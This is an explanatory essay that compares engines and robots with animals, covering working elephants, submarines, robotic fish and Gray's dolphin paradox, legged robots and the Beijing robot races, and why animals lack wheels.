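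Elephants kept their work longest in forests. FAO's *Elephants in Logging Operations*, a guide from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, describes logging in Sri Lanka around 1990. An elephant dragged logs of up to two tons at about 2 kilometres an hour and rested for a minute or two after each heave. It worked six or seven hours a day on about 200 days a year. The wheeled tractors that loggers call skidders were faster, but the elephant had other advantages:

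- Rough ground: it needed a path only about a metre wide and found its own way round obstacles, whereas a skidder needed a cleared trail.
- Small loads: many of the forest plots were only 5 to 20 hectares, too small to justify expensive equipment.
- Fuel: it ate plants beside the trail as it worked, although it needed up to 250 kilograms of food a day.
- Repairs: it never had to wait for imported spare parts.
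- Price: it cost $10,000 to $15,000, while a skidder cost about $150,000.

The FAO wanted loggers to use more elephants, and its cost comparison favours them. It gives monthly running costs of $520 for an elephant and $795 for a skidder, but not how many logs each moved. A skidder that hauled twice as many logs would have been cheaper to run per log. Some elephants also lost two or three months a year to musth, when bulls are too dangerous to work.

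FAO reported that in Myanmar in the 1990s, the owner of any fit elephant could find paid work. The forest there supplied food for the working elephants and also new workers, since wild bulls fathered many of their calves. By 2001 machines had replaced elephants in many of Kerala's timber mills, where the ground was easier. According to a thesis on those mills, elephants were still more manoeuvrable. Steam engines had changed mining and transport because they delivered so much power, even though they could not feed themselves, breed or step over a fallen tree. Where a job required those abilities, more power was not enough to replace the animal.

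### From elephants to intelligence

The comparison between steam engines and elephants has no clear origin as an argument about intelligence. *Elephant Strong as Forty Men*, an old item in the magazine Farm and Fireside, rates one elephant as equal to eight horses and likens the tractor to a mechanical elephant, but it is only about farm work. In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses to warn that machines might displace workers, but the mass unemployment he feared had not arrived decades later. The closest argument about intelligence itself is AISafety.info's comparison of thinking machines with bulldozers.

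Some people doubt that AI can compete with human beings because the brain uses so little energy. A contributor to *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* answers that the electricity for a computer using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than the local minimum wage. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer would need 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and $30 at 15 cents. The claim is therefore true only where electricity is cheap or wages are high, and it leaves out the price of the computer. Mine owners with waste coal to burn could likewise ignore the inefficiency of a Newcomen engine, but those in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, paid Watt to reduce it.

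## Submarines and fish

Submarines and fish weigh about as much as the water they displace, so unlike aeroplanes and birds they need almost no power to stay up. At a steady speed, their propulsion only has to overcome drag. Engineers have often assumed that fish and dolphins swim using less energy than any machine would, partly because of a Cambridge zoologist's 1936 calculation about a dolphin. In later measurements, machines mostly did better at steady travel in a straight line, and animals at starting, turning and moving in tight spaces.

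### How a propeller and a tail push water

A submarine's propeller, like the Wrights', is a set of rotating wings. It pushes water backwards, and the reaction drives the vessel forwards. A fish also pushes water backwards, but by bending its body, as Zhu, White and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tuna robotics*. A wave of bending travels from head to tail, growing as it goes and moving backwards faster than the fish moves forwards. Each time the tail reverses at the end of a sweep, it sheds a vortex, a spinning mass of water. Vortices from left and right sweeps spin in opposite directions, and a jet of fast water flows backwards between them. To swim faster, a fish mainly beats its tail more often.

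The power that a submarine or a fish needs is

power = ½ × ρ × C_D × A × v³ ÷ η

where ρ is the density of the water, C_D the drag coefficient, A the surface area in contact with the water, v the speed and η the efficiency of the whole propulsion system. Drag grows roughly as the square of speed, and power is drag times speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power.

Phillips, Haroutunian and colleagues, in *Nature in Engineering for Monitoring the Oceans*, apply this to a streamlined vehicle 2 metres long and 29 centimetres thick, with an efficiency of 0.5. Its surface area is 1.42 square metres, and at 2 metres per second its drag coefficient is about 0.0048. It therefore needs

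½ × 1,025 × 0.0048 × 1.42 × 2³ ÷ 0.5 ≈ 56 watts

Half of this power overcomes a drag of 14 newtons. The motor, the gears and the wake waste the rest.

The wake wastes energy because the propeller leaves the water moving. If water leaves the propeller at a speed v_jet relative to the vessel, the highest possible efficiency of the propeller is

ideal efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + v_jet ÷ v)

A propeller's thrust equals the mass of water that passes through it each second times the increase in the water's speed. For the same thrust, a propeller is more efficient if it moves more water and speeds it up less. A small propeller that takes in 7 kilograms of water a second has to speed it up from 2 to 4 metres per second to produce 14 newtons, so its ideal efficiency is 2 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 2), or 0.67. A larger propeller that takes in 28 kilograms a second has to speed it up only from 2 to 2.5 metres per second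 to produce the same thrust, so its ideal efficiency is 0.89.

A broad tail propels an animal efficiently. Phillips and colleagues cite propulsive efficiencies of 0.81 for a bottlenose dolphin and 0.9 for a false killer whale, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for a typical propeller. An eel, which bends its whole body, reaches only about 0.5, and a sunfish rowing with its side fins reaches less than 0.2. Engineers have struggled to reproduce the best figures. One group measured 0.87 for a flapping foil that moved like a tuna's tail, but a second group reached only 0.715.

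### Why a large swimmer looks efficient

A submarine's size gives it an advantage over a fish, however it is propelled. As with Newcomb's steamships, doubling its length roughly halves its drag per tonne at the same speed. A submarine 100 metres long therefore has roughly a hundredth of the drag per tonne of a one-metre fish with the same shape and speed. It would use less energy per tonne even if its engine and propeller needed ten times as much energy as the fish's muscles and tail to overcome the same drag.

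Size has the same effect among animals. A blue whale uses less energy per unit of weight than a tuna swimming the same distance, according to The Conversation's *Jellyfish are the most energy efficient swimmers, new metric confirms*. The engineer Neelesh Patankar and his colleagues devised the metric to compare animals of very different sizes, and jellyfish rank first on it.

Speed affects the comparison too. A vehicle's computers and sensors draw power, known as the hotel load, whether or not it is moving. If the two-metre vehicle has a hotel load of 50 watts, it uses about 58 joules per metre at 1 metre per second, 53 at 2 and 112 at 4. At low speed the hotel load drains the battery for longer over each metre, while at high speed most of the energy goes to overcoming drag. An animal's energy use per metre follows a similar U-shaped curve as speed increases, because animals use energy even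 at rest. A fair comparison therefore uses an animal and a machine of similar mass, each at its most economical speed.

### Gray's paradox

The 1936 calculation began with a dolphin in the Indian Ocean. It passed a 136-foot ship from stern to bow in just under seven seconds while the ship was making 8½ knots, so it was swimming at about 20 knots, or 33 feet per second. James Gray, in *Studies in Animal Locomotion VI. The Propulsive Powers of the Dolphin*, worked out the power that this required:

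1. A rigid body of the dolphin's size and shape would meet 42.5 pounds of drag at that speed, and overcoming it would take 2.6 horsepower.
2. Highly trained oarsmen produce about 0.01 horsepower per pound of muscle.
3. The dolphin would therefore need 260 pounds of muscle. It weighed only about 200 pounds in total, and Gray estimated that its swimming muscles weighed about 35.

Either dolphin muscle was at least seven times as powerful as that of other mammals, or the drag was much lower than Gray had assumed. He preferred the second explanation. He had based his drag figure on turbulent flow, in which the water next to the skin swirls and mixes. If the flow were laminar, with the water sliding past in smooth layers, the drag would fall to 4.9 pounds, and 30 pounds of ordinary muscle would be enough.

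Gray thought the dolphin's movements might keep the flow of water over its body smooth. He used rods to make flexible rubber models move like a fish, filmed particles in the water, and saw that the water near the tail accelerated backwards. This could reduce turbulence, but he acknowledged that his models were too small to show whether it did.

Others looked for the answer in the dolphin's skin. In 1960 Max Kramer reported that a coating modelled on dolphin skin cut a torpedo's drag by 59 per cent. Cold War navies were interested because they wanted faster submarines and torpedoes, as the biologist Frank Fish recounts in *A Porpoise for Power*. Later attempts to confirm Kramer's result failed.

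Gray's main mistake was in the figure for muscle power, because he compared a seven-second sprint with rowing that lasted several minutes. Muscle fibres adapted for short bursts can work without oxygen and deliver much more power. A longer review, *The myth and reality of Gray's paradox* (Fish, 2006), converts Gray's estimate of the power needed to 122 watts per kilogram of muscle and estimates that a sprinting dolphin could produce about 110. Because the power needed grows as the cube of speed, overestimating the dolphin's speed by less than 4 per cent would account for the difference. The dolphin may also have been riding the waves around the ship.

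Gray's proposed solution also lacks support. According to the same review, nobody has shown that dolphins keep the flow laminar over their whole bodies, and estimates of drag on actively swimming dolphins are generally higher than the figure for a flat plate in turbulent flow. Biologists later had two bottlenose dolphins swim through a curtain of tiny bubbles and calculated their thrust from the swirls their tails left behind. The resulting drag was at least three times the turbulent flat-plate figure. If drag is also this high in a sprint, a dolphin's muscles must supply more power than Gray thought it needed.

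The review *Swimming with robots* describes the opposite result in a robotic tuna, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built partly to test Gray's paradox. They reported that it needed significantly less power to swim than they needed to tow it straight and rigid. Swimming movements may therefore reduce drag in some bodies, but this does not support Gray's argument for a sevenfold saving in dolphins. When an animal seems to do better than physics allows, it makes sense to check that the figures being compared describe the same kind of effort before looking for a special property of its skin.

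Dolphins owe much of their low drag to a streamlined shape, which submarines share. Submarine hulls have resembled dolphins since the USS Albacore of 1953, although Fish notes that designers arrived at the shape independently. The proportions do not have to be exact. In Phillips and colleagues' model, drag is lowest when a body is about 6.4 times as long as it is thick, but drag varies by less than 5 per cent for ratios between 4 and 12.

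### Vehicles and animals of similar size

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot submarine that carries its own energy. Phillips and colleagues compared AUVs with marine animals, each at its most energy-efficient speed. They found that a marine mammal used 4.3 times as much energy as a typical AUV of the same displacement. The difference would have been larger if they had included the most energy-efficient vehicles.

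AUVs have a much smaller advantage over fish than over marine mammals. At 100 kilograms, the trend lines in the same chapter give a cost of transport of about 0.21 for marine mammals, 0.07 for salmon-like fish and 0.05 for AUVs. The figure for fish is less certain because it extends a trend measured on smaller fish.

Mammals use more energy to travel than AUVs do, mainly because they have to keep warm and alive. Apart from propulsion, they use about ten times as much power as AUVs of similar mass. When researchers subtract the energy used to stay warm, the mammals' cost of transport approaches that of salmon.

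Propulsion explains some of the difference as well. A false killer whale's tail passes on 90 per cent of the work it receives, but its muscles waste much of the energy in its food:

| Stage | False killer whale | AUV with propeller |
|---|---|---|
| Food to ATP | 0.5 | – |
| Muscle or motor | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gearbox and shaft | – | 0.86 |
| Tail or propeller | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Whole system | 0.23 | 0.54 |

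Although the whale's propulsor is more efficient than the AUV's, its overall efficiency is lower. But the AUV's overall figure counts from the energy in a charged battery, while the whale's counts from the energy in its food. Phillips and colleagues put the efficiency of the best diesel engines at about 0.4. If such an engine charged the battery, the AUV's overall efficiency would be about 0.22, almost the same as the whale's.

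Silver eels are among the cheapest swimmers to run. Researchers simulated the eels' migration to their spawning ground by making nine of them, with an average mass of 915 grams, swim 5,500 kilometres in a tunnel. At 0.37 metres per second, this takes about 170 days. The eels used 3.45 megajoules per kilogram of body mass, which gives a cost of transport of

3,450,000 ÷ (9.8 × 5,500,000) ≈ 0.064

An AUV as light as an eel would score about 0.19 if the trend for larger vehicles held at that size. Eels owe their efficiency to using very little energy at rest, not to their way of swimming, which wastes more energy in the wake than a trout's does.

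The machines with the longest ranges also have a low hotel load, the power used for everything except propulsion. An underwater glider has no propeller. It uses a pump to make itself heavier or lighter than water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. The Seaglider, which weighs about 60 kilograms, has travelled more than 4,900 kilometres by keeping its hotel load below one watt. This leaves little power for scientific instruments, and gliders move at only 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, about the speed of the eels.

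Eels have a similar range at less than a sixtieth of the weight because, like monarch butterflies, they use fat as fuel. A one-kilogram robot with a fifth of its mass in batteries like the Zephyr's would drain them after about 510 kilometres if it used energy at the eel's rate.

### Robotic fish

Even if a tail wastes less energy in the wake than a propeller, driving it with a motor can waste energy elsewhere. A motor rotates and a tail swings, so the machine needs cranks, cables or a motor that keeps reversing, all of which can cause losses. Many papers on robotic fish don't report the efficiency of the whole system. Phillips and colleagues note that in many cases a propeller could drive the vehicle just as fast on less power.

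Zhu and colleagues measured the energy used in swimming by their Tunabot, a 25.5-centimetre robot modelled on scans of yellowfin tuna. A motor in the head swings the rear of the body. The tail fin, the robot's only fin, pivots on a second joint, and elastic bands pull it back as tendons would. The robot swam in a flow tank while threads held it level and wires supplied its power.

The Tunabot beat its tail up to 15 times a second, faster than the 10 beats a second the team recorded in metre-long tuna, and reached 4 body lengths per second, or about 1 metre per second. Most earlier robots had reached 1.5 lengths per second or less. But when both beat their tails 3.5 times a second, a mackerel swam nearly twice as fast as the robot. The robot's rigid tail met the water at angles of up to 50 degrees, steep enough for the flow to separate from it, while a mackerel's flexible tail mostly stayed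 within about 20 degrees.

At its most efficient speed, the Tunabot used 3.9 joules per metre, compared with the 0.44 that Zhu and colleagues give for tuna. Based on the trend for salmon, a fish with the Tunabot's mass of 306 grams would use about 0.9 joules per metre. The robot therefore needs at least four times as much energy as a fish to swim the same distance.

Later robots change their stiffness as they swim, as fish do. One from the University of Virginia tightens or relaxes its tail joint to suit its speed, and swims at about two body lengths per second. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multimodal swimming gaits in a reconfigurable modular soft robotic fish*, describe a robot with four joints along its body. To lock a joint, a pump draws air out of the layered strips that brace it, pressing the layers together. With every joint free, the robot bends along its whole length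 like an eel and can turn within a radius of 0.26 body lengths, or about 17 centimetres. With the first three joints locked, it swims like a tuna, at up to 1.24 body lengths per second. It can switch between the two gaits in less than a second.

*OmniFish* (November 2026) compares five ways of swimming in one robot and reports a similar result for speed. The fastest and most efficient way confined movement almost entirely to the tail, and the tuna-like mode came second. The result may apply only to this robot, because its more flexible arrangements lost more of their tail movement at high frequencies.

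Soft robots can be very expensive to run. A swimmer modelled on the feather star, a relative of the starfish, reached 1.64 body lengths per second at a cost of transport of about 17.6, according to *Minimal-actuation feather star–inspired soft swimmers for multimodal 3D maneuverability*. Differences in size explain some of the spread in these figures:

| Swimmer | Mass | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
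| AUV with propeller (trend) | 100 kg | 0.05 |
| Silver eel | 0.9 kg | 0.064 |
| Salmon-like fish (trend) | 0.3 kg | 0.3 |
| Tunabot | 0.3 kg | 1.3 |
| Feather-star swimmer | Small robot | 17.6 |

Copying the motion of a fish has therefore not reproduced its economy. The most economical machines use propellers or change their buoyancy.

### Cruising and manoeuvring

Large submarines are faster than any dolphin. The Soviet K-222 reached about 44 knots, while the fastest dolphins in Fish's review swam at little more than 21. Builders of robotic fish prefer to measure speed in body lengths per second, which reverses the order. K-222, about 107 metres long, covered about 0.2 lengths a second, whereas some fish exceed 20. Absolute speed matters for crossing an ocean, but a fish chasing prey its own size needs to cover its own length quickly.

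Machines also hold the records for load and depth. A large missile submarine carries more than a hundred people and over a thousand tonnes of missiles. In 1960 the Trieste took two people to the deepest part of the ocean, nearly 11 kilometres down. The deepest fish ever filmed was at about 8.3 kilometres. But the Trieste did little except sink and rise, and most naval submarines stay within a few hundred metres of the surface. Many fish and whales dive deeper than that. Fish also find their own food and spend their whole lives under water, while a nuclear submarine can stay down for about three months before its crew runs short of food.

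A large hull has little drag for its weight, so a submarine needs little energy to move relative to its weight. Its engine also needs only enough thrust to match the drag at top speed, and this low thrust relative to weight makes the submarine slow to start. Even the two-metre vehicle, with 14 newtons of thrust and a mass of 88 kilograms, has only 0.16 newtons per kilogram. Bottlenose dolphins starting from rest have produced more than 7 newtons per kilogram, over forty times as much.

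Engineers can build a box-shaped vehicle for tight spaces, with several propellers that let it hover and turn on the spot, but its blunt shape raises its drag and makes it poor at long journeys. A sunfish uses the same body for manoeuvring and travelling. It rows with its side fins among obstacles, which wastes energy but allows fine control, and also uses its tail above about 1.5 body lengths per second. Robots are beginning to adapt to different tasks in a similar way. *Morphing median fin enhances untethered bionic robotic tuna's linear acceleration* (2024) describes a robotic tuna with a folding fin on its back. Raising the fin is meant to help the robot accelerate and turn, but slows its cruising by 3 to 17 per cent, so the robot can fold it away.

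Quietness is harder to judge. A fast propeller can lower the pressure on its blades until the water boils into bubbles, which collapse noisily. Submarines avoid this by moving slowly or staying deep, but their machinery still makes some noise. A slowly beating tail doesn't create these bubbles, though a robotic fish may still have a noisy motor or, like Wang and colleagues' robot, a vacuum pump.

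Submarines carry loads long distances through open water as well as fish do, and usually better. As Dijkstra's remark implies, whether this counts as swimming depends on what the word means. No submarine has come close to a fish at darting, turning within its own length and cruising efficiently, all with the same small body. The swimming robots of 2026 can turn within their own length, but they are still far slower relative to their length than the fastest fish.

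## Why machines win some comparisons and lose others

A robotic fish's motor can be more efficient than muscle, yet the robot may still use several times as much energy as a fish of its size. Legged robots have a similar problem, and its causes are better studied on land than in water. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) found in *Why animals can outrun robots* that most parts of a robot are as good as an animal's or better, but the whole robot runs worse. Since then, robots in Beijing have beaten human running records from 100 metres to the half-marathon.

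### Good parts, poor runners

Burden and colleagues compared running animals and robots on range, agility and robustness, and animals led on all three. Range is the distance a runner can cover on its own, and agility includes speed, jumping and turning. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or the ground changes. Ranger, a two-legged robot from Cornell University, once walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single battery charge, using half the energy a walking human needs to move the same weight the same distance. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. A horse can run at every stage of its growth, from foal to an adult 20 times heavier, and many insects can shed a leg to escape a predator. Robots lose much of their range and agility if someone adds a heavy load or damages a leg. Robustness has no agreed scale, so that part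 of the comparison depends on examples like these.

To find out whether animals simply have better parts, the researchers divided each runner into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*, gives these figures:

| Subsystem | Measure | Animal | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Usable energy per kilogram of store | 6.7 kWh (fat) | 2.7 kWh (petrol), 0.2 kWh (battery) |
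| Power | Power per kilogram of power plant | 1.2 kW | 0.2 kW (petrol engine), 10.9 kW (battery) |
| Frame | Strength divided by density, kPa·m³/kg | Under 90 (bone, insect cuticle) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque per kilogram | 6–133 N·m | 14–164 N·m (electric motor) |
| Actuation | Power per kilogram | 50–350 W | 1,000–10,000 W (electric motor) |
| Sensing | Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | About 10 |
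| Control | Signal delay, as a share of a leg's natural swing time | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
| Control | Number of neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million (artificial) |

Fat gives animals a clear advantage over batteries. The article says that a kilogram of fat holds about 50 times as much usable energy as a kilogram of battery, although the figures in the table give about 33 times. The comparison also flatters fat, because it counts the energy that reaches the muscle as ATP. Muscle fibres turn only about 30 per cent of that into work, while electric motors can exceed 90 per cent. Measured as mechanical work, a kilogram of fat yields

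6.7 × 0.3 ≈ 2.0 kilowatt-hours

and a kilogram of battery about 0.18, so fat leads by a factor of 11. It does not lead petrol, because the 2.7 kilowatt-hours in the table already allow for losses in the engine.

Animals also carry more fuel for their mass than robots do. Burden estimates that fat makes up about 18 per cent of a 100-kilogram person, while batteries made up 9 per cent of the mass of four typical robots. Per kilogram of body mass, the person's stored energy can do more than 20 times as much mechanical work as the robots'.

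Torque shows why a good part may not improve the whole robot. Muscle produces two to five times as much torque per kilogram as a motor that drives a joint directly. Gears can close the gap, but they add mass, waste energy and make the leg harder for outside forces to move. A 10:1 gear multiplies the motor's torque by ten, but when the foot hits the ground, the rotor resists the sudden movement as if it were a hundred times as hard to turn. Engineers often add a spring between the gear and the leg to absorb the shock, but then they have to control the spring as well.

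Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg that combined the best parts of animals and machines, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, thousands of sensors, fast electronic signals and an enormous artificial brain. They suspected that roboticists still could not make it run as well as an animal, because nobody knows how to put the parts together. Each combination creates new trade-offs, the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, and there are far too many combinations to try.

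This conclusion is a judgement reached by elimination rather than by experiment. But animals have far more neurons and strain sensors than robots, and either could matter. Burden and colleagues doubt that running needs a large brain, since some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Wasps do not run on two legs, though, so they may not show how many neurons that takes.

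RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), provides better evidence that integration matters. It completed a marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that its builders found that walking robots lose about two-thirds of their energy as heat in the motors and their drive electronics. A motor that can reach 90 per cent efficiency does so only at suitable speeds and loads. When a leg holds up a body without moving much, its motors produce heat and very little work.

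The KAIST team made the legs lighter, chose motors that needed less current for the same torque, and used the saved mass for a larger battery. They trained the robot in simulation to put its feet down softly and to avoid slipping or overheating. It can also recharge its battery when running downhill. RAIBO2 uses less energy per kilogram per kilometre than an average human runner, and goes about three times as far on a charge as other four-legged robots. It cannot find its own way, so a person had to steer it by remote control. KAIST RAI Lab reports that the members of the operating team covered 10 kilometres each.

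### The Beijing races

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Operators guided the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The rules, set out in Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), allowed teams to change batteries and replace a robot during the race.

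A year later, a robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning found its own way along the course. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes more than ten types of terrain on the route, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. Robots ran in a separate lane from the human runners and started 30 seconds apart. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so a remote-controlled Honor robot that finished in 48:19 was given a time of 57:59.

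Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people had to help it up before it could finish, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Teams were allowed to change batteries, although Yang's *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (2025) reported that the organisers had announced heavier penalties for doing so. The engineer Katie Byl told Krywko that humanoids racing in China had needed several battery changes from a support team, which she compared to a "mobile pit crew". The Verge Today's *Humanoid robot half marathon record* (2026) reports that only 47 of 102 teams finished.

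Much of the improvement in speed comes from motors and cooling. De (2026) explains why in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon*. A runner falls slightly between steps, and each leg has to reverse that fall while its foot is on the ground. A robot can run faster by taking longer strides, spending less time on the ground at each step, or both. With less time on the ground, the leg has to push harder, which takes more torque, and the heat in an electric motor grows as the square of its torque.

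A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Over a whole stride, the ground has to push a runner up with an average force equal to its weight. If one foot or the other is on the ground for half the time, the average push during contact is twice the runner's weight. If contact falls to a third of the time, the push rises to three times its weight. With the legs in the same position, torque rises in proportion, so the heat produced over the whole stride changes by a factor of

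(3 ÷ 2)² × (⅓ ÷ ½) = 1.5

A heavier motor of the same length heats up less for the same torque, but it adds weight to the robot. Honor's engineers used liquid cooling instead. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives the flow as more than four litres a minute. If the liquid were water and warmed by 10°C passing the motors, it would remove about 2.8 kilowatts of heat. A rival team from the robot maker Unitree reportedly gave its robot a backpack of ice.

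In August 2026, new versions of Tiangong Ultra beat human records at shorter distances, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports:

| Distance | Best robot | Human men's record | Average speed, robot and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 and 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 and 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 and 7.3 m/s |
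| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 and 6.1 m/s |

The robot Tiangong Ultra ran faster on average over 1,500 metres than Usain Bolt did over 100. Human record speed falls by 30 per cent between those two distances, but the robot's falls by only 8 per cent. Even the best sprinters tire within seconds and slow down in the last 20 metres of the 100, while a motor can keep going until it overheats or its battery runs down.

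The robot won with a different gait from Bolt's. He took 41 steps, whereas Tiangong Ultra seems to have taken more than 50 shorter, quicker ones in its first record run, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). One robotics professor thought this gait suited its motors. At the start, Bolt reacted to the gun in 0.146 seconds, but Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second, apparently because it had missed the signal. Its wires carry signals far faster than Bolt's nerves do, so the delay must have come from elsewhere in the system.

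After the final, several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier. The Associated Press article *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) describes staff putting out sparks with fire extinguishers and carrying almost all the robots away on stretchers. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for an investment fund, told Live Science that the robots' builders had removed wrists, hands and several joints to save weight.

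In Scientific American, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, dismissed the half-marathon as a "publicity stunt" because the robot had not shown that it could run safely among people. De also thinks it is unfair to compare robots with human runners, but he sees the record as an engineering milestone like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, even though Deep Blue could not move the pieces itself. He thinks the fair comparison is with the previous year's robots, which took more than three times as long.

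The races show that a two-legged machine can run faster than a person, but people are slow for their size, so the result does not extend to animals in general. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012. The races also tested robustness very little, and Burden and colleagues' account still fits the evidence on robustness. But the records suggest that a team that aims only for speed can make a lot of progress with better parts and a simpler task.

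### What an animal's body has to do besides run

Burden and colleagues find the robots' poor performance "particularly galling" because animals have to meet demands that robots do not. An animal grows from a single cell, repairs itself and carries everything it needs to reproduce. Every generation of its ancestors also had to survive long enough to breed, which limited how far each could depart from a design that already worked.

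The French biologist François Jacob, in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), compared natural selection to a tinkerer. Unlike an engineer, who starts with a plan and obtains the materials and tools it requires, a tinkerer uses whatever is to hand, often for a new purpose. One of Jacob's examples was the lung. Some fish in stagnant water swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger gullet surface did better, and over many generations a pouch of the gullet became a lung. Each stage had to be useful to the fish that had it, whether or not it led to the best possible lung.

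If Jacob is right, animals should contain arrangements that no engineer would choose. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx is one. It runs from the brain down the whole neck, passes under a large artery near the heart and goes back up to the throat, a detour of several metres. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route past a gill artery. As necks grew longer in later animals, the nerve stayed hooked under the artery, and no small change could free it. The example confirms that ancestry can leave a poor design in place, but not that the design does much harm, since the detour probably makes little difference to the giraffe.

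An individual animal also has to keep functioning while it grows. A foal has to stand and run soon after birth, on legs that will later carry a much heavier body. An aeroplane does not have to fly while it is half built. Some insects partly escape this condition. A caterpillar stops feeding, breaks down much of its body inside a pupa and rebuilds it as a butterfly. This works only because it has stored enough food and can survive for days or weeks while hardly moving.

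These demands also give animals some of their advantages. Muscles and bones need a blood supply, which takes up space and adds weight but also lets them heal. Growth and repair are therefore mostly handicaps when the comparison is a race on a prepared track, but they are abilities when it takes place in a forest far from a workshop.

### Why animals have no wheels

People often cite the wheel as something evolution could not produce. A wheel has to turn freely on its axle, so blood vessels and nerves that crossed the gap would twist and tear. A partly formed wheel would also be of little use, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to one.

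Bacteria, however, do have rotating parts. Many species swim with a flagellum, a stiff corkscrew of protein. A motor at its base, about 45 nanometres across, spins it hundreds of times a second, powered by charged particles flowing through the cell's membrane. The flagellum is not alive, so it needs no blood supply. The cell lengthens it by pushing new protein through its hollow core to the tip.

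Size makes this possible. Molecules drift through water by diffusion, and the time they take to cover a distance x is roughly

time = x² ÷ (2 × D)

where D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for small molecules. They cross a micrometre, about the width of a bacterium, in half a thousandth of a second. A centimetre takes about 14 hours. A living wheel as large as a mouse's foot would therefore need blood vessels, whereas a bacterium can supply its motor by diffusion alone.

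There is another explanation: animals might have little use for wheels even if they could grow them. The American biologist Michael LaBarbera argued this in *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983). Wheels work well on hard, flat surfaces, which are rare in nature, and badly on soft ground and among obstacles. To get a wheel of radius r over a step of height h by pushing at its axle, the push has to exceed the weight on the wheel multiplied by

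√(r² − (r − h)²) ÷ (r − h)

To get over a stone 3 centimetres high, a cartwheel with a radius of 30 centimetres needs a horizontal push at the axle of about 0.5 times the weight on the wheel. A wheel with a radius of 4 centimetres needs 3.9 times the weight, and a wheel with a radius of 3 centimetres cannot get over the stone at all, however hard the push. Most animals are small, so if they had wheels, most would meet many obstacles as high as their wheels.

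Human history supports LaBarbera. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), Richard Bulliet described how people across much of the Middle East gave up carts for many centuries because camels carried goods more cheaply and did not need roads. Both explanations are probably partly true. Wheels would have been hard for large animals to evolve because of their blood vessels, and of little use to them on rough ground.

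Either way, the absence of wheeled animals does not prove the shared-limit claim that a wheeled machine must be impossible or inferior. But a car's advantage over a horse depends partly on the road, which someone has to build.

### What engineers can draw on

Engineers can use temperatures that would kill any animal. Most proteins stop working at temperatures well below the boiling point of water, whereas smelting iron takes more than 1,000°C. This matters for engines, which need a large difference in temperature, and for materials. In Burden's tables, stainless steel is about twice as strong as bone for its density, and carbon fibre is about six times as strong. Carbon fibre is not a metal, but manufacturers make it by heating plastic fibres to well over 1,000°C, so the ability to use heat seems to matter more than the ability to use metal.

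They can also leave part of the system outside the machine. A steam engine relied on miners for fuel, and the robots in Beijing relied on people for batteries and repairs. By Burden's figures, a petrol pump refuels a vehicle tens of thousands of times as fast as digestion refuels a person, even after allowing for the mass of the equipment. The rate at which the body can absorb food limits a person who runs for 100 days to about 40 kilometres a day.

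A machine can have a single purpose, whereas an albatross's wing has to flap, fold against the body and regrow its feathers as well as glide. The wing may be a good compromise, but the bird's maximum lift-to-drag ratio is only about 20. The best sailplanes, whose long, rigid wings do none of those other things, exceed 60. Some of the difference is due to size, because friction matters less on a larger wing, but a bird probably couldn't live on land and at sea with wings of those proportions.

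Burden and colleagues estimate that animal lineages have had between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations as robots, but improvements spread more easily among robots. Engineers can copy an improvement from one robot to another, whereas a change that helps a cockroach run does nothing for a cheetah. Many simulated robots can also practise at the same time and pool their experience. This may explain how the half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds in a year.

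The American biologist Steven Vogel compared nature's designs with human technology in *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998). Living things mostly have curved surfaces and are made of wet, flexible materials, while people prefer to build with dry, stiff materials, metals and right angles. A cell is far smaller than the body it helps to build, whereas a factory is usually larger than its products. Vogel did not consider either technology better overall, and he thought copying nature had led to fewer inventions than people suppose.

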